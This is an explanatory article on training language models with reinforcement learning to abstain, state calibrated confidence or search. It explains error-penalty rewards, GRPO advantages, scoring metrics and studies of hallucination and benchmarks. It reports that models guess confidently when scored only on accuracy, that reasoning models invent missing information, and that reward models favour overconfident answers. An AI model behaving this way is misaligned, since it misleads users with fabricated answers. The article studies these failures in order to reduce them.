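# Can reinforcement learning teach a language model to admit what it does not know and look for the answer?

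## What the model should learn, and how to measure it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a vast amount of existing text. If asked for the capital of France, it gives "Paris" by far the highest probability. No single date is that probable for the birthday of a little-known chemist, but the model will usually give one anyway, because a date tends to follow such a question, and its answer will sound as confident as the one about Paris. Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. Most users would rather the model said "I don't know" or looked the date up.

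Researchers sometimes call the willingness to admit ignorance and look for the answer epistemic humility, and much recent work tries to teach it to language models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. A model can learn to sound humble (with hedges, apologies and reminders to consult a professional) without becoming more reliable, so a trainer first has to decide which behaviours count as humility.

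### Four behaviours and three kinds of missing knowledge

The model can respond in four ways that an observer can check. It can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. It can answer with a confidence report, which is a stated probability that the answer is right. It can search if it is a search agent, meaning that it has a tool for sending queries and reading the results. Or it can ask the user for information missing from the question. Each response has a drawback. Abstaining discards a guess that might have been useful, such as one with a 45% chance of being right. A confidence report keeps the guess but leaves the decision to a reader who may ignore the number. Searching takes time and can return bad pages, and asking tries the user's patience.

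The right response depends on why the answer is missing. Often other people have written the fact down, but this model can't produce it. The usual definition of "know" is statistical. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, drew 30 answers from a model for each question and used the fraction that were right as the degree to which the model knew the answer. This measure can overstate knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer from memory and those it can't. This boundary differs from model to model and shifts with further training.

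In other cases the documents provide insufficient evidence. Models often work from pages that a search or a user has supplied, and those pages may neither settle nor contradict the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) creates such cases from HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining two paragraphs. It removes neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each in a third of the questions, and always leaves eight paragraphs in total, so that the length doesn't reveal whether any are missing. A model may still know the answer from its original training, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it read the documents well.

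Other questions have no answer to find. "Who was the first woman to walk on Mars?" rests on a false premise. "What time does the library close?" has no single answer until the user specifies which library.

"I don't know" is a defensible reply in all of these cases but the best reply in few of them. A search will often supply a fact that the model lacks, and may supply one that the documents lack, but it can't find the first woman on Mars, so the useful reply to that question points out the false premise. Older work on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) gives some reason to expect that training will affect these cases differently. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish refusals due to ambiguity, where the categories overlap, from refusals due to novelty, where the training data held nothing like the input. Many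 standard classifiers can detect ambiguity but not novelty. This distinction differs from the one above, but it suggests that a detector for one kind of ignorance can miss another completely.

### What reinforcement learning does to a model

Training starts with an existing model and a set of questions with known answers. The model writes several responses to each question, choosing words with some randomness so that the responses differ. A grader, which can be as simple as a comparison with a reference answer, gives each response a score called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small experiment in which the model saw each of 504 questions three times and wrote eight responses each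 time, for a total of 12,096 responses in one training run of 252 updates.

In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method behind much of this work, a response counts as better if its reward is above the average for the model's responses to the same question. The difference between its reward and that average, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the adjustment to the model.

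Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. On a hard question, the model's eight responses include one correct answer, two abstentions and five errors. The average is −0.5, so the correct answer has an advantage of +1.5, each abstention +0.5 and each error −0.5. Abstaining becomes more likely on questions like this one. On an easy question, with six correct answers, one abstention and one error, the average is +0.625, so the abstention has an advantage of −0.625 and abstaining becomes less likely. The average depends on how often the model succeeds on each question, so nobody has to label questions as hard or easy.

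The method can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. If none of the eight responses is an abstention, training on them neither encourages nor discourages abstaining. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Versions of GRPO calculate the advantage differently. Terven and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other seven responses, which is equivalent to subtracting the average of all eight, apart from a factor of 8/7. They also skip the step that divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

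Many trainers add a KL anchor, a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is meant to stop the optimisation from damaging the model's other abilities or drifting into odd phrasings that the grader scores highly. A coefficient sets its strength. Terven and colleagues used 0.04, whereas Damani and colleagues left the anchor out. If the starting model almost never abstains, the anchor also makes it harder for the trained model to learn to abstain.

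### The answer threshold

The example above fixed the price of a mistake at one point without saying why. Call that price λ, the error penalty, and keep 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. Rewards of this form, with separate values for the three outcomes, are three-way rewards. If an answer has probability p of being right, then giving it earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

and abstaining earns nothing. Answering is the better bet when p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, and so

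p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. When λ = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. This is the case under a right-or-wrong reward, which scores an abstention the same as an error.

The usual source for this rule is *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derives the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c, and the system should classify the input only when p > 1 − c. A refusal loss of 0.2 therefore gives a threshold of 0.8, the same as an error penalty of λ = 4. In general, λ = (1 − c)/c.

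Recent papers write the same rule in other ways. Terven and colleagues start from the threshold, τ, and give a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The expected reward for answering is then p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when p > τ. If τ = λ/(1 + λ), these rewards are the earlier ones divided by 1 + λ.

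| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold τ | Rewards as 1, 0, −λ | Rewards as 1 − τ, 0, −τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1, 0, −4 | 0.2, 0, −0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1, 0, −9 | 0.1, 0, −0.9 |

Dividing the rewards by a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it does matter in practice. At λ = 9 the rewards in the third column are ten times those in the fourth, so unless the trainer rescales them, a KL anchor with the same coefficient is a tenth as strong relative to them. The τ form also makes a limit of group comparison easy to see. Terven and colleagues point out that in a group that contains only answers, changing τ shifts every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the shift. The penalty set by τ therefore affects training only through groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

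Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, want each question to tell the test-taker to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same formula solved for the penalty. For t = 0.75, their text gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Several national exams have used similar rules. They concede that the right penalty depends on the harm a wrong answer would do in a particular application, which a general test cannot take into account, but a stated threshold at least lets the test-taker know how mistakes will be scored.

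So far this section has described which behavior scores best, which doesn't guarantee that a model can estimate p. Chow's rule assumes that the system's confidence scores are true probabilities, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it stops being the right rule when they are only estimates from data. This is less of a problem for abstention, because the system only needs to know whether p is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Reporting confidence well requires more, because the reported value has to be accurate across the whole range.

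The same arithmetic applies to searching and asking if each carries a penalty. A search with a penalty of k points is worthwhile when reading the results would raise the model's best expected score, before the penalty, by more than k.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 46 right. After training, it answers only 40 of them and gets 34 right. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, is now 40%. Selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Accuracy over all the questions has dropped from 46% to 34%, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank the model lower after training.

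Utility is the average score per question under a chosen error penalty λ. The trained model's utility is (34 − 6)/100 = +0.28 at λ = 1 and (34 − 54)/100 = −0.20 at λ = 9.

| Behaviour | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100, 46 right | −0.08 | −1.70 | −4.40 |
| Answers 40, 34 right | +0.28 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training helped at every penalty, but at λ = 9 a user would still do better with a program that answers "I don't know" to every question, because 85% of the trained model's answers are right and the threshold is 90%. On the τ scale, utility equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ), so it is positive only if accuracy among the answers given exceeds the threshold τ, however many questions the model answers.

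Every results table should include "always abstain" as a baseline, because it is hard to beat when errors are heavily penalized. It is trivial to build and contains no knowledge, and its selective risk is undefined because it never answers. Terven and colleagues tested nine systems built on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. All nine had negative average utility on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that none of them had been trained on. On TriviaQA, the trivia set used for training, three of the four reinforcement-learning variants were also negative. Strict grading accounts for some of this, since an answer counted as right only if it matched a listed reference, and a partial review by hand found 40 correct answers marked wrong. After those corrections, the best system on NQ-Open scored −0.004, with an interval from −0.015 to +0.006, about the same as the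 zero it would have scored by always abstaining.

It is hard to compare two models that abstain at different rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gets 4.95% of all questions right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it kept only its surest answers. Utility, the share of questions answered right minus λ times the share answered wrong, ranks the two models, but the ranking depends on λ. At λ = 1 the second model scores 0.64 and the first 0.049, while at λ = 9 the second scores 0 and the first 0.045.

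Their remedy is to compare selective risk at matched coverage. If a system gives each answer a confidence score and shows only the answers that score above a threshold, varying the threshold produces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under that curve (AURC, lower is better) summarizes it. A model trained to abstain on its own normally gives a single point, so the fair test is to set the other system's threshold to give the same coverage and then compare error rates on the questions each one answers. Without some such control, a model could produce fewer hallucinations simply by withholding answers at random.

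Even at matched coverage, a model's risk may be lower because it has become better at answering, or because it has become better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by following what happens to each question. In the example, suppose that the trained model used to get 45 of the 60 questions it declines wrong and the other 15 right. That leaves 9 of the original 54 errors among the questions it still answers. Only 6 errors remain, so it must also have corrected 3. The 45 out of 60 measures how well it chooses which questions to decline, and the 3 corrections out of 40 answers measure how much better it answers. A claim that the model has learned humility depends on the first figure, because ordinary training for accuracy can produce the second.

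### Scoring stated confidence

The main goal for confidence reports is calibration, which means that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this goal. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence (usually ten groups), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions into every group, while others divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, so small differences between ECE figures from different papers don't mean much.

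The Brier score scores each answer separately as (q − outcome)² and averages the results, where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% gets 0.25. A model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right, so the score can be used as a reward.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

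Two artificial models show why one of these isn't enough. The first is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help decide which answers to withhold. The second is right half the time and states 99% for its right answers and 98% for its wrong ones. Its ECE is close to 0.49, but its AUROC is 1. The second is far better for abstention, because some spare questions would show that the threshold belongs between 98% and 99%. Rescaling can't help the first, because it gives every answer the same confidence. Qwen3-14B falls between these extremes. When Terven and colleagues used 500 spare questions to rescale its confidence in its TriviaQA answers, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before, with the AUROC still at 0.779.

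The result also depends on which answers go into the calculation. If a model has already withheld its doubtful answers, the remaining set is different and may be easier. Terven and colleagues therefore scored all their confidence estimates on one common set of answers, before any filtering.

### Is there a signal to train on?

Reward can teach a model to abstain when some internal signal is low. If no signal tracked whether its answer would be right, the model would abstain at random, and the best policy would be to answer every question or none.

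The classic evidence that there is one comes from Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, now several generations old. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options matched how often those options were right, and the match improved with size. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true. They call the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and bunched around 50%. When the prompt included examples and a few of the model's other attempts for comparison, answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general.

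They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Trained on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Its results on other tasks were uneven: 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, much worse than stating 50% every time. Adding the other tasks (except the maths problems) to the training data raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108. So the model could learn to predict its success on LAMBADA, but training on trivia alone hadn't taught it to.

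P(IK) also rose when the model was given a relevant document, though it hadn't been trained for this. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model put its chance of knowing the answer at 18%. That estimate rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. However, when the researchers replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

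P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different texts, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the questions only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409; on those only B got right, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. P(IK) therefore partly reflects what the individual model knows, but the difference is small, about six percentage points. General difficulty is often a good enough guide to when a model should abstain, but it will fail where the model's knowledge is unusual, for instance on an easy question that its training data didn't cover.

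Those experiments mostly concerned models trained only to imitate text. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at models that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback and found them badly calibrated. A single adjustment to the spread of the models' probabilities corrected most of the error, which suggests that they still largely gave higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues reprint a figure from OpenAI that shows a similar pattern in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

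*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the signal when they decide to abstain. The researchers gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of other possible factors, such as the question's topic. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also compared the network's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted the difference while the model was answering. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence this way and more when they lowered it.

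This is the strongest evidence so far that the connection is causal, though I would put less weight on the intervention itself than on its direction agreeing with the other evidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a wide margin between the best answer and the abstain option, so the difference they added may include some preference for or against abstaining that is separate from confidence.

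## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches guessing

Models guess so much partly because a right-or-wrong reward gives guessing a higher expected score than abstaining. They can guess often even if their confidence tracks whether they will be right and affects whether they abstain. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, for 64 points. If it abstains on those 40, it gets 60 points. If each error instead subtracts λ = 1 point, guessing earns only 64 − 36 = 28 points, while abstaining still earns 60. The two policies tie at λ = 1/9, where the answer threshold equals the 10% hit rate.

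Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a right-or-wrong reward can train the model not to abstain. In the earlier example of a hard question, the model's eight responses included one correct answer, two abstentions and five errors. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average is 0.125, so the correct answer has an advantage of +0.875 and the abstentions and errors all have −0.125. At λ = 1, the same abstentions had +0.5. An abstention now receives the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is zero when no response is correct and negative when at least one is. If the model guesses seven times with a 10% chance of being right each time and abstains once, at least one guess will be right 52% of the time, and training will then make abstaining less likely.

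Rewarding only correct answers also seems to make a model's stated confidence too high. In experiments on models with a few billion parameters, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models trained with a correctness-only reward were overconfident, while those trained with rewards based on the Brier score were well calibrated.

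### How pretraining produces false statements

Models make things up before this training begins. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) traces the errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, revises the argument. Its central theorem implies that a model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

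The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It counts as accepting a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. With V as the number of valid statements, the theorem is

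error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model's own writing lands above the cut-off and how often real text does.

Birthdays show why this holds. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it gives every date a low probability, below the cut-off. Suppose true statements of this kind make up 20% of the text. On the test, the model wrongly rejects all of them, but its error rate is only 10% because true statements are half the test. When it writes, a model that imitates the text faithfully will produce low-probability statements 20% of the time. Among these, false statements outnumber true ones by hundreds to one, so nearly all of them will be wrong and the error rate will be close to 20%, twice the rate on the test.

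Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and they conclude that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Calibration in this sense is different from reporting confidence accurately. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday imitates its training text poorly, but it may still be able to state accurately how likely its best guess is to be right.

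To estimate how many facts a model will fail to learn, the theory borrows an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that have appeared exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. For arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should therefore be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

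error rate ≥ (share appearing once) − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of 100 million birthday facts appear once, the two middle terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving about 18% minus δ. With only a million facts, the term in N alone would take off 12 points, so the bound says little about small datasets. It also says nothing about capital cities, which the text mentions over and over, and models do rarely get those wrong.

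Language models are notorious for inventing references, but one-off facts don't explain these errors as well, because publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Their general theorem allows for such errors but doesn't predict them. Language models are more clearly ill-suited to counting letters, because they process text in chunks of several letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

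The theory also uses a limited notion of truth. It extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala in which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is whatever could appear in the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The newer theorem treats errors as a separate category but assumes that the training text contains none. Real text contains plenty, so actual error rates may well be higher than the bound.

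Cleaning the training text and adding many examples of people admitting ignorance would not remove the theorem's bound. But the bound applies only to models straight after pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and later training could move a model closer to that behavior.

### Tests with no credit for "I don't know"

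Further training after pretraining has made hallucinations rarer. To explain why they persist, Kalai and colleagues point to the tests that developers use to compare models. They examined ten influential benchmarks, with tasks ranging from graduate-level science questions to software repairs, and found that nine marked each response only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

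Two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling the models how their answers would be scored.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at λ = 1, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

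On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points, despite making more than three times as many errors. Neither model beats the always-abstain baseline.

The example also weakens the claim that models keep guessing because of benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on this test, so a developer that cares about hallucinations can accept a worse score. Benchmarks influence which models developers choose, but no experiment here measures how strongly. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing more directly, because training uses the score to adjust the model.

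Error penalties are an old remedy, and some developers already report scores that include them. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that counts +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. They propose stating the penalty in each question, which they now call an open rubric, and they want the main benchmarks to adopt it because few people look at special hallucination tests. If the rule is hidden, a developer has to choose between a model that abstains often and one that rarely does. If the rule is in the question, one model could do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. The 2025 paper calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

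The 2026 paper tests whether open rubrics would change a developer's incentives. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models, which makes each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA, this reduced errors but cut the accuracy of all four models, for example from 49% to 42% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With an open rubric, it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

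At a penalty of zero, where the rubric called for a best guess, the researchers replaced the safeguard with a different step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains there were only one or two points, so they don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy. They do show that a developer could build a system that follows the stated rule without scoring lower on the accuracy leaderboard. The researchers also acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty, so a model might do well on tests with open rubrics and still guess too much in ordinary use.

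### What reasoning training did to abstention

Many recent models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers often train this skill with right-or-wrong rewards on maths and code. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined how such training affects a model's willingness to abstain. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and some ask for a personal opinion. Others depend on events after the model's training or leave out a necessary detail. For instance, one question gives a dog's dose of medicine per kilogram but not the dog's weight. They also made new questions from existing maths and science tests by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question.

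A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response was an abstention. Caveats and remarks about missing information counted, as well as "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models' responses, which matter most here, is less certain. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by refusing every question, but the researchers also checked how often abstentions were appropriate and found that they usually were.

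Average recall barely changed across Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even on maths and science questions, which the training had emphasised. These models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its recall on unanswerable ones stayed flat or got worse. A similar experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

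These two models are limited evidence about the effect of rewards, because both learned to reason by imitating stronger models' solutions, without reinforcement learning of their own. Their habit of always reaching an answer may have come from those solutions.

Tülu 3 provides a more direct test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Recall mostly improved as the model imitated good responses and then learned from people's or models' preferences between responses. It dropped after the last stage, reinforcement learning on maths problems and instructions whose results a program could check. The same pattern appeared in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The one major exception was questions with missing context, where recall had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage, perhaps because the examples contained few such questions.

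The Tülu result is consistent with the effect expected from right-or-wrong rewards, but the choice of questions may matter as much as the reward. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining is never the best possible response, and even a high penalty for errors would only teach the model to abstain on problems it finds difficult. It could still fail to notice that the dog's weight is missing. Separating the two causes would require training the same model under both rewards, with and without unanswerable questions.

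At least some of the loss seems to occur when the model decides to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it had the full reasoning than when it had only the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Training needs to connect this signal, which such models already have, to their final answers.

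### Human preferences can punish hedging

Some reinforcement learning uses human preferences instead of a reference answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of two responses they prefer. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its scores as the reward for the language model. Unless the people check the facts, they may prefer a confident, complete answer to a hedged one, and the reward model will learn that preference.

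Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. In some comparisons, the two responses differed only in that one came with a high confidence score and the other with a low one. Every reward model they tested favoured high confidence, some much more than others. The researchers also tested language models before and after RLHF on five datasets, covering object counting, school maths, professional knowledge, science and common misconceptions. After RLHF, the models consistently stated too much confidence in their answers.

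This bias can be worse than a right-or-wrong reward, under which a model gains nothing by answering if its guess is certain to be wrong. A reward model that scores any confident answer above an admission of ignorance effectively sets a negative penalty for errors. Under the WildBench instructions, for example, a model could gain a couple of points by replacing "I don't know" with a fluent but partly false answer. WildBench is a test and not a training reward, but a reward model that scored answers similarly would encourage the same behavior.

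Preference training doesn't have to have this effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the preference stage of Tülu 3 improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. That stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Kirichenko and colleagues measured whether the model answered at all, while Leng and colleagues measured the confidence attached to answers. Developers can influence both behaviours through their choice of response pairs, for instance by including pairs in which the preferred response admits ignorance and the rejected one makes something up.

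### Is it enough to state the penalty?

The easiest remedy would be to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, without changing its training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 of the best models then available, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, using questions from GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers told the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. Another version had no penalty.

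The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score zero. Reasoning models were no better than the others, and some were among the least responsive to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that instructions can't override a habit of answering built over thousands of training steps.

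That conclusion is too strong for some later models. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions without scoring instructions, but on only 1.5% when given a rubric with an instruction to guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Kalai and colleagues also gave the four leading models in their 2026 experiment a rubric with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. The next table gives their average scores per question at λ = 1.

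| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the two-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and it helped Grok 4 a great deal. The two experiments might conflict because the second used newer models and different questions. A model asked for an obscure date may have nothing to reason from, whereas a maths problem or a medical exam question gives it material, and the reasoning usually ends in something that looks like an answer. The second experiment also described the rule as partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, but a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggested that this wording mattered little. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should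 abstain, which also raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

So a prompt can change how often a model abstains, at least in newer models and on some kinds of question, but it hasn't made them abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the 2026 experiment scored below zero with only the stated rule, so they would have done better by never answering. The two-answer check improved their scores at those penalties too, so disagreement between a model's own answers contained information about its errors that it had not used with the stated rule alone. Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy was to move the penalty from the prompt to the training reward.

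## Rewarding "I don't know" directly

Moving the penalty into training means replacing the right-or-wrong reward with one that has three levels, for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The model, the questions and the update rule stay the same.

### What happens inside one group

Suppose a model writes four responses to a question. One is correct, one is "I don't know" and two are wrong. At λ = 1 the rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.25. Standard GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.83 here. The advantages are about +1.51 for the correct answer, +0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each error, so training makes the abstention a little more likely.

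Under a right-or-wrong reward, the same four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, and the abstention gets the same −0.58 as the errors. Some trainers give −1 instead of 0 for everything except a correct answer, but the advantages stay the same because the subtraction and division cancel out the change.

| Error penalty λ | Correct answer | Abstention | Each error |
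|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | +1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| 9 | +1.10 | +0.89 | −1.00 |

In a group with c correct answers and w wrong ones, an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when c < λw. Equivalently, the share of attempts that are right, c/(c + w), is below the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). In the example, one attempt in three is right, so the abstention breaks even at λ = 0.5, where the threshold is one third. GRPO therefore applies the threshold rule to each question, using the group's share of correct attempts in place of p. A handful of responses gives only a rough estimate of p, so the model needs many questions to learn the rule well.

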